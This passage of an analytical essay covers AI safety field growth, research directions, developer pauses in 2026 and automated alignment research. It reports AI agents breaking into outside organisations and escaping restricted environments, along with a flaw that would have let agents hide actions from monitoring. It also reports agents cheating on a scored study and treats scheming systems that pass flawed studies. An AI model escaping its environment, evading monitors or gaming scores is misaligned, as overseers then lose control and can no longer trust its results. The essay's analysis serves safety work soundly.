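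Outsiders have little power to reverse such a change later. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A federal jury rejected the case because he had sued too late, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission.

### The case for more founders

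Petersson still thinks safety founders neglect magnitude. He believes AI safety has far too few entrepreneurial engineers compared with researchers and philosophers, though he bases this on his own experience of trying to hire such engineers. One reader replied that constantly having to weigh impact against profit is a bad sign. The same reader thinks startups are valuable mainly for creating new things, and that a team of six can do this as well as a team of sixty.

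Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who start organisations or train newcomers. Kidd helps run MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. He says that would-be founders go elsewhere as a result, and that the field has too few places for the people who want to join it. He argues that hiring individual researchers is too slow for the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, so it needs people who enable others to do more. He says he has less evidence for these opinions than he would like and, as a founder, an obvious conflict of interest.

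The tenfold target requires only slightly faster growth than the current rate. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical safety work, and estimates that this part of the field grows by about 30% a year. At that rate it would grow eightfold in eight years, while tenfold growth in the same period would take 33% a year. Hundredfold growth would take 78% a year and, if organisations kept their present average of about ten people, around 4,900 organisations, so Kidd is right that growth on that scale would depend on founders.

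The 2026 series for people launching safety projects gives other reasons to think the field is slow. Some would-be founders never start because they assume someone must already be doing the work that obviously needs doing. Others launch a tool, have 12 users six months later, and keep adding features, hoping something will change. According to the series, most projects will also probably have little effect or even do harm, since a few produce most of the impact. That is a reason to make many attempts, as in Luu's arithmetic of repeated trials, but only if the failures are harmless.

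Petersson argues that founders may also have more counterfactual impact, because their organisations might not exist without them. This argument overstates a founder's contribution if her staff would have done good safety work elsewhere. If the benchmark team hired 25 people away from other safety groups, the field would not have gained 25 people.

### What fast growth does to a movement

In 2014, Ord recommended growth but warned that building a movement too quickly could make it noisier, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. He considered reducing the risk of collapse a particularly important kind of self-improvement, because a movement that collapses also loses all its later growth.

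A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* explains how values can change by recalling "Eternal September". Each autumn, new students used to join the discussion groups of the early internet and learn their customs from older members. From 1993, newcomers arrived all year round in numbers too large to teach, and the customs disappeared. If a movement grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up g/(1 + g) of its members:

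| Growth per year | Growth over eight years | Members in their first year | Older members per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 times | 23% | 3.3 |
| 33% | 10 times | 25% | 3.0 |
| 78% | 100 times | 44% | 1.3 |
| 500% (the benchmark team, for one year) | | 83% | 0.2 |

When the field grows 30% a year, it has about three existing members for each newcomer, and they can explain why the field works on what it does. At 78%, it has only about one, who probably joined recently too. The benchmark team's founders would each have five people to teach while running a much larger organisation.

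Kidd and one of his critics disagree about whether this has already happened at MATS. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd says mentors' ratings, coding scores and later job placements have all improved. The critic thinks the typical participant has become worse for the field, and claims that half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. Someone who attended both an early and a recent cohort found this "somewhat true", but thought most people in the recent cohort were very concerned about the risk.

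Both could be right, because a programme can raise its standards and still admit fewer people who share its aim. As an invented example, suppose a programme once had 100 applicants, 80 of whom already cared about catastrophic risk, and now has 2,000, of whom 300 do. If it selects on coding ability, and coding ability is unrelated to caring about the risk, its participants will be much better programmers, but the share who care will fall from 80% to 15%. Another commenter suggests the same explanation, that people with a long-standing interest in safety had mostly applied to the early cohorts. MATS can teach newcomers about the risk, as long as it checks whether they have learned about it.

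Multiplying people's work also multiplies mistakes about direction. One commenter helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping for the effects Kidd describes. The participant the commenter most clearly persuaded to work on AI safety quit an unrelated job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But a recruiter may redirect someone's career in one conversation and never see most of the results, and the people who are persuaded most quickly may also be the most confused about what would help.

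Another participant in the discussion thinks few safety startups could do much harm, because so many people are already working to make AI more powerful. The exceptions would include a new frontier AI company, and they matter a great deal. One of Kidd's critics points out that the best-known founders associated with AI safety started OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Do researchers add up?

In *AI alignment researchers don't seem to stack*, Soares gives a different reason to doubt that more people would help. Researchers would stack if quadrupling a skilled team let it finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares sees little sign of this in alignment, because able newcomers with ideas of their own tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. If he is right, even a very large recruitment drive would save little of the serial time that the hardest work needs.

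A critic of Kidd's adds that people tend to slip from the right problem to an easier, useless one. He accuses MATS of replacing mentors who worked on real problems in alignment with mentors who don't. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two mentors who both did important research, and that a committee of experts had advised on the decision. The critic also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but good management does not correct the direction he objects to.

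Neither Kidd nor Soares offers measurements, and they may be generalising from different kinds of work. Some work divides easily among teams, such as testing 20 models for ten kinds of failure, securing computers against theft, explaining AI policy to officials in many countries, and repeating other people's experiments (which Navaie's pilot study suggests is rare). Someone can do these jobs well without sharing a founder's vision. Founders and managers are valuable for this kind of work, and a field that leaves it to a few gifted individuals will be too slow.

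Soares's argument fits conceptual research, where the task is to find the right question. Ten more people may produce ten more opinions about what it is. A funder could give three researchers secure salaries for ten years instead of hiring thirty for one year. If one of the three finds a question that others can work on separately, hiring will become useful.

Thirty people could write and run the benchmark team's tasks much faster than five, but they might be no faster at finding out what counts as hiding a failure and whether it matters in real use. If the team grows before it has settled those questions, it will produce a large benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

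Founding an organisation that depends on such judgements also takes experience. One commenter on Kidd's post advises most people to work in the field first, since a founder has no mentor to defer to and often gets no clear feedback when she is wrong. He is happy for experienced researchers to have co-founders from outside the field. A co-founder like this would let the benchmark team grow without turning its best researchers into managers.

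### The field as a portfolio

A single organisation can pursue one direction and accept that it may be wrong. If the whole field does the same, nobody will be working on the alternatives when the mistake comes to light. Suppose that there are 90 researchers and three possible directions. Exactly one of them would prevent a catastrophe if researchers finished it in time, and nobody has any idea which. If n people work on the right direction, they finish in time with probability

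1 − exp(−n/30)

Each extra person therefore helps less than the one before. The last column of the table adds a cost of spreading out, by assuming that each direction uses up 20 people on management, shared tools and training before anyone else makes progress:

| Researchers in each direction | Chance of success | Chance with 20 people of overhead per direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 0 and 0 | 32% | 30% |
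| 45, 45 and 0 | 52% | 38% |
| 30, 30 and 30 | 63% | 28% |

A single team of all 90 people is 95% likely to finish, but there is a two-in-three chance that its work is useless. Three teams of 30, each working in a different direction, are each only 63% likely to finish, but together they are twice as likely as the single team to prevent the catastrophe. Once overhead is included, three directions become the worst choice, because each team has only ten people left to do the research, and two directions become the best.

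Knowing more about the directions helps less than one might expect. If researchers think one direction has a 60% chance of being right and the others 20% each, putting everyone on the first gives a 57% chance of success without the overhead, which is still lower than the chance with an even split. The best division is about 52, 19 and 19 people, which gives a 68% chance of success.

The benefit of spreading out also depends on the size of the field. With only nine researchers and no overhead, concentrating gives 8.6% and spreading out gives 9.5%, so spreading out is hardly worth the trouble. As a field grows, it has more reason to put new people into neglected directions. One of Kidd's readers worries that the usual advice to founders instead produces a fifth company that tests models or a fourth interpretability lab, and would rather see founders look for problems that everyone else has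 dropped. By this arithmetic, Soares's observation is less discouraging than it first seems, because researchers who set out on their own cover more directions, even though they don't speed up each other's work.

Funding several research directions spreads risk only if they can fail separately. If three projects depend on the same assumption, funding all three adds overheads without spreading the risk that the assumption is wrong. One commenter argues that any safety nonprofit that wants to grow very large needs money from one funder, Open Philanthropy, whose outlook he considers close to Anthropic's. If he is right, large nonprofits may end up sharing assumptions.

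### Developers that changed pace in 2026

The largest AI developers faced the same choice between growth and direction in 2026, with far more at stake. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

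By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together, because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

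OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer for a more immediate reason: in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used those two weeks to attack and strengthen its research environments and to expand monitoring. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment on a smaller scale.

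OpenAI said the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). This estimate excludes the engineers' time and whatever the company lost by releasing models later.

Anthropic paused some of its work too, after its models breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

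Despite these measures, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

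This kind of pause has a clear purpose, since agents either escape from an environment or fail to. Alignment is harder to check in a few weeks, because good behaviour in small trials is weak evidence about behaviour in the large run that the trials are meant to approve.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted the extra six weeks or more to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still opposes stopping AI development, but according to WPXI's *Anthropic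 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants the industry to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough" to be safe.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment projects. This could matter more than the one-time delay, which makes later models arrive six weeks later but doesn't slow progress after that. If those staff stay on alignment, they will keep changing what the company produces.

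Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic delayed the start of training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products on time, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. But the blog's author believes that the company did move the date. In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

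Nobody has published the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after the company raised $81 billion, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, although they clearly didn't panic.

As of early December, OpenAI has resumed training its most capable models, while Anthropic is waiting until at least January, or longer if it is not satisfied by then. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed that companies track their pace by publishing perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would need a measure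 like this to slow down together, but perplexity would not show whether a model had become better at deceiving people or breaking into computers.

### Does pausing alone help careless rivals?

The main objection to one company pausing is that less careful rivals will overtake it. Amodei takes this seriously because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. While Anthropic waited in November, OpenAI released two new models and Google released Gemini Neon.

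Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much safer the pause makes the company and how much less careful its rivals are. Suppose that a company has a 60% chance of being the first to build a dangerously powerful system. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but if its rival gets there first, the chance is 10%. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 7%. A pause would lower the company's own figure from 5% to 3% but raise the chance that the rival gets there first from 40% to q. The overall risk is then

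3% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

This stays below 7% as long as q is less than about 57%, so the company can give up a good deal of its lead and still reduce the risk. But if the pause leaves the company's own figure at 5%, any increase in q raises the overall risk. If the rival is just as careful as the company, the pause cannot increase the risk in this example, whoever wins. The objection is strongest when a company believes it is much safer than its competitors, which is also the belief it has the most incentive to hold.

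ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the same objection for a whole country. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might not shrink much. Limiting American computing power would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. This is a reasonable argument for American regulation, but it is much less reassuring for a single company, because its American rivals depend less on copying it.

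Amodei defends staying at the front by arguing for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and others adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also encouraging a race to superintelligence, and that a company could set an example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think will get them hired. If so, Anthropic could misjudge how many of its new staff share its aims.

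### Checks before approving growth

Boards and funders may soon have to make many more decisions about growth. Anthropic's co-founders and some of its employees have pledged to give away large parts of their wealth, and the stock market listing should make that easier. Before approving the benchmark team's plan to hire 25 people, a board or funder could make these checks:

- Ask for a decision that the work has changed, and speak to the person who made it.
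- Ask what the tenth new person would do that the first nine could not. If the answer is to help work out what to measure, the team isn't ready to grow.
- Limit the share of staff in their first year. A limit of one third allows growth of 50% a year, so going from 5 people to 30 would take more than four years. A limit of one half allows the team to double each year and takes about two and a half. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2028 may accept the faster rate, but should then set aside much of the founders' time for teaching.
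- Interview new staff after six months about why the project exists and what result would show that it had failed. Their answers will reveal a change of direction sooner than the annual report.
- Read the contracts. The team should keep the right to publish bad results about its customers, and no customer should be large enough to close it by leaving. If investors have votes, the board should know which of them could together replace the director or change the aim.
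- Ask what harm the project could do at six times its present size.
- Find out who else works on the same problem. The money may do more good in a direction that nobody has tried, provided that it can pay for enough people to get past the overhead.
- Release the money in stages. The board should decide beforehand what evidence would justify the next stage, what would make it pause hiring, and who outside the team will check.

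## Directing research done by AI systems

AI agents can already write code, run experiments and draft papers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of running one at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. If agents take over most of this work, people will spend most of their time choosing what to research and judging the results.

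### How much faster a project can get

Suppose that choosing the question and judging the results take up 30% of a project's time, and that agents make the other 70% ten times faster. The project then takes 30% + 7% = 37% as long as before, so it is 2.7 times as fast. Even if the agents did their part instantly, it would still take 30% as long, so it can never be more than 3.3 times as fast. In general, if a share s of the time stays the same and the rest becomes k times faster,

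speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent choosing and judging | Speed-up if the rest is ten times faster | Speed-up if the rest is instant | New share spent choosing and judging (rest ten times faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 53% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 91% |

In the 30% case, a researcher who halved the time she spends choosing and judging would raise the speed-up from 2.7 to 4.5, more than infinitely fast agents alone would give her. However, the easiest way to halve that time is to judge carelessly.

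Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that its researchers will spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also predicts that computing power, which the formula leaves out, will limit progress.

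If agents cut the time to build the benchmark from 26 weeks to 2.6, the benchmark team loses less time to a planning mistake. Doing the parts in the worst order then takes 8.5 weeks on average before the team finishes or gives up, instead of nearly 32. The best order still starts with the developer interviews and takes 3.4 weeks. Agents don't make a bad score any more likely to change a release decision, which was the weakest step in the team's theory of change.

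### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had much more computing power.

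People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced, but this is only weak evidence that they do little planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program.

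Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A new employee fixes a broken button when asked. A more experienced one, told to find out why a network is slow, works out how to do it. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code, but agents could write a large share of the code without ever choosing which problems to work on.

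In September, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL5, it would also notice the problem and decide what to do about it, but Anthropic found no area where it did this.

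Anthropic calculated the 26% from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might let them check such figures. The 26% is also a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster Anthropic works. If that share took up no human time and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, since people have to supervise it.

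In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a March poll of 130 research staff, however, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. Both could be right, because if a third of the work gets no faster, quadrupling the speed of the rest only doubles the overall speed. The staff may also have estimated badly. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

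Most of this faster research was not about safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for research done by AI. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because when work helped safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work. Still, speeding up all research at a company with this balance mostly makes its models more capable.

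### Ten failures that a program could score

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research comes from Chen and colleagues. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, where a model accepts a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, they had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train it out of a small open model. The study comes partly from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

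Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one the method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, whose scores Chen and colleagues combined with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores). A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and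 ignoring the others. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when an auditing tool tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not generalise. The people who chose several benchmarks for each failure therefore did an essential part of the research. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and the study reported no methods from those attempts.

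Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, for ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and had no chance to improve their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Still, being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage, and the one Luu's argument for speed predicts.

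In another experiment, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the researchers' ideas were only about methods, such as how to reduce sycophancy. People had already decided that sycophancy was worth reducing, which benchmarks would measure it and what side effects were unacceptable, and all the agents worked within those decisions.

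An early test on a much larger model also went well. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment-related training. Nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further training on other tasks.

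### Two questions that nobody could score automatically

Agents did much worse when they had to work out what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for the AI model and additional money for experiments.

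The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, which resembled the authors' first attempts. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

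Failure in a small experiment is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being good, and a small test passes 30% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. If the idea fails, its chance of being good falls only to 16%. Failing a larger test that passes 90% of good ideas would lower that chance to under 3%. Researchers ought to be able to run the larger test when execution is cheap, but both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

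Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. They did report their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the data went against them. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because the reviewers were never given one.

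Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they acknowledge could have influenced the study. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A repeat of the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. More recent models may do better.

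Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so the underlying model doesn't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. In the study of ten alignment failures, an agent whose method didn't work lost about half an hour and learned of the failure from a program's output. In the NeurIPS experiments, each agent had to decide whether an idea had failed or the test had been too weak.

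### Keeping pace or producing convincing mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. The benchmark team has tasks of several kinds:

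| Task | How someone could check the result |
|---|---|
| Repair a task that crashes | Run it |
| Train an agent to hide fewer failures | Score it on tests that nobody used in training |
| Decide whether scores predict real behaviour | Compare them with records of real use, if a developer shares them |
| Decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a much more powerful agent | No safe test exists |

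Bowkis and colleagues consider dividing effort between research directions to be a hard task to judge. They expect AI systems to make mistakes on such tasks that people will struggle to find. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. Some mistakes will also look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might put the word "test" in a file name, which reveals to the model it is studying that the model is being tested. As agents produce more research, people will also have less time to read each piece.

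A large body of research can also mislead people even when every study in it is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). A safe system would pass any study of its behaviour, and a scheming one would pass each study half the time. If the system passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if the assumption is wrong, a scheming system would pass every study. The chance that the system is scheming is then still about 9%, and running 90 more studies on the same assumption would hardly change it. AI agents make such studies easy to run, and the agents tend to share assumptions because they are copies of the same model.

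The best argument for automating alignment research anyway is that capabilities researchers are automating theirs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that there is a real chance of doing it safely, though there are many ways to fail. He thinks human researchers alone may be too slow to keep up. He would begin with empirical research, where experiments provide feedback, and use the resulting systems to help with conceptual problems.

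The time-share formula shows why safety could fall behind even with this help. Suppose that dangerous capabilities and the safety work they require are both six years away at today's pace, and that agents make carrying out research ten times faster in both fields. If choosing and judging take 10% of the time in capabilities research and 50% in safety, capabilities researchers finish in 1.1 years and safety researchers in 3.3. If safety researchers refused to use agents, they would still need six. Using agents would therefore cut safety's delay from nearly five years to about two, but the safety work would still come too late. To close the rest of the gap, people would have to find faster ways to judge safety research reliably, or slow down capabilities.

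Capabilities research may always be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by something as objective as revenue, and can recover from most failures and try again. Alignment researchers may have no measure that objective, and may not be able to recover from most failures.

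Wentworth's complaint about researchers who choose problems because they are workable also becomes more serious when agents can carry out research with little effort. If agents can improve any score overnight, funders and managers will be tempted to assign them whatever problems already have a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They also worry that failures appearing only after days of work will take much longer to study than the ones in their experiment.

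Each side of this dispute has a strong case for a different kind of work. If safety researchers refused to use agents on known, measurable failures, they would lose their cheapest source of help and do little to stop capabilities researchers from using agents. But agents' success at this work is weak evidence that they can be trusted to decide whether a much more capable system is safe.

### Will AI also choose better directions?

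AI systems are getting better at some research decisions. Anthropic compared the next steps its best model proposed in research sessions with the ones human researchers chose. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But these decisions fall within projects that someone has already chosen, and skill at making them doesn't guarantee skill at choosing which problems to work on.

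AI agents could eventually get far more practice at choosing research problems than a person gets in a career, because many agents that each finish a project in a week could together make thousands of choices. This practice would help in fields where the outcome of a project is clear. In alignment, though, the agents would learn which projects improve a proxy for success, and could become very good at choosing projects that look successful.

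AI agents may also make the field less varied. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power-seeking. The agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the published literature. If that literature is wrong, a field that relied on such agents could end up with thousands of projects that all fail for the same reason. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only unusual ideas, the best method did much better in the audit for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. Human researchers may therefore add most by choosing problems and assumptions that agents would not pick on their own.

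AI agents might also help with slow theoretical work. If they think faster than people, they could shorten the 25-year stretches of serial research that Soares describes. Hiring more researchers can't do that. The evidence from open-ended research is discouraging so far, because the agents in the NeurIPS experiments rushed through their early ideas and then stopped looking for new ones.

### How to direct a team of agents

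Before each run, a research lead directing AI agents should write down the question, the test that would answer it, and what she would do after each possible result. If no result would change what she does, she can skip the run. She should also decide how large an experiment must be before an agent may drop an idea, keep one test hidden from the agents, and let them report that they have found nothing. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe each method before seeing its results, and a program then locked the description so the agents couldn't adjust their explanation afterwards.

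In the benchmark project, the lead might ask whether agents that hide failures on the pilot tasks also hide them in a customer's records. She would specify how many records to examine and what level of agreement would justify building the full benchmark. Without these instructions, the research agents could produce hundreds of new tasks by the end of the week, and the team would feel it was making progress without knowing whether the full benchmark was worth building.

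She should also limit how much the agents produce to what people can review. Suppose that 20% of the agents' results contain a serious error. A careful review takes four hours and catches 80% of errors, while a quick one takes 48 minutes and catches 20%. In a 40-hour week, a reviewer can check ten results carefully or 50 quickly:

| | Ten careful reviews | 50 quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results accepted | 8 | 40 |
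| Flawed results accepted | 0.4 | 8 |
| Share of accepted results that are sound | 95% | 83% |
| Chance that ten accepted results are all sound | 61% | 16% |

The quick reviews are better for finding promising ideas to test again, because they yield five times as many sound results. But if a release decision depends on ten results all being right, the careful reviews are far better, so the lead has to know what the results are for before deciding how many agents to run. The last row assumes that errors occur independently, but copies of one model may make the same mistake in all ten results.

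When nobody can review all of the work, a researcher can have someone outside the project check a random sample from scratch. The sample has to be random because agents or eager colleagues would tend to pick the most impressive results. If ten checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). After 30 clean checks, the limit falls to about 10%. The checkers should use different data and, if they use AI, a different model, so that they are less likely to share the original agents' assumptions.

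These limits apply only if the reviewers recognise the errors they see. The lead can test this by adapting a proposal from Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team has agents hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them. If her reviewers find only six of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing many real ones too, and she should give the agents less to do until the reviewers improve.
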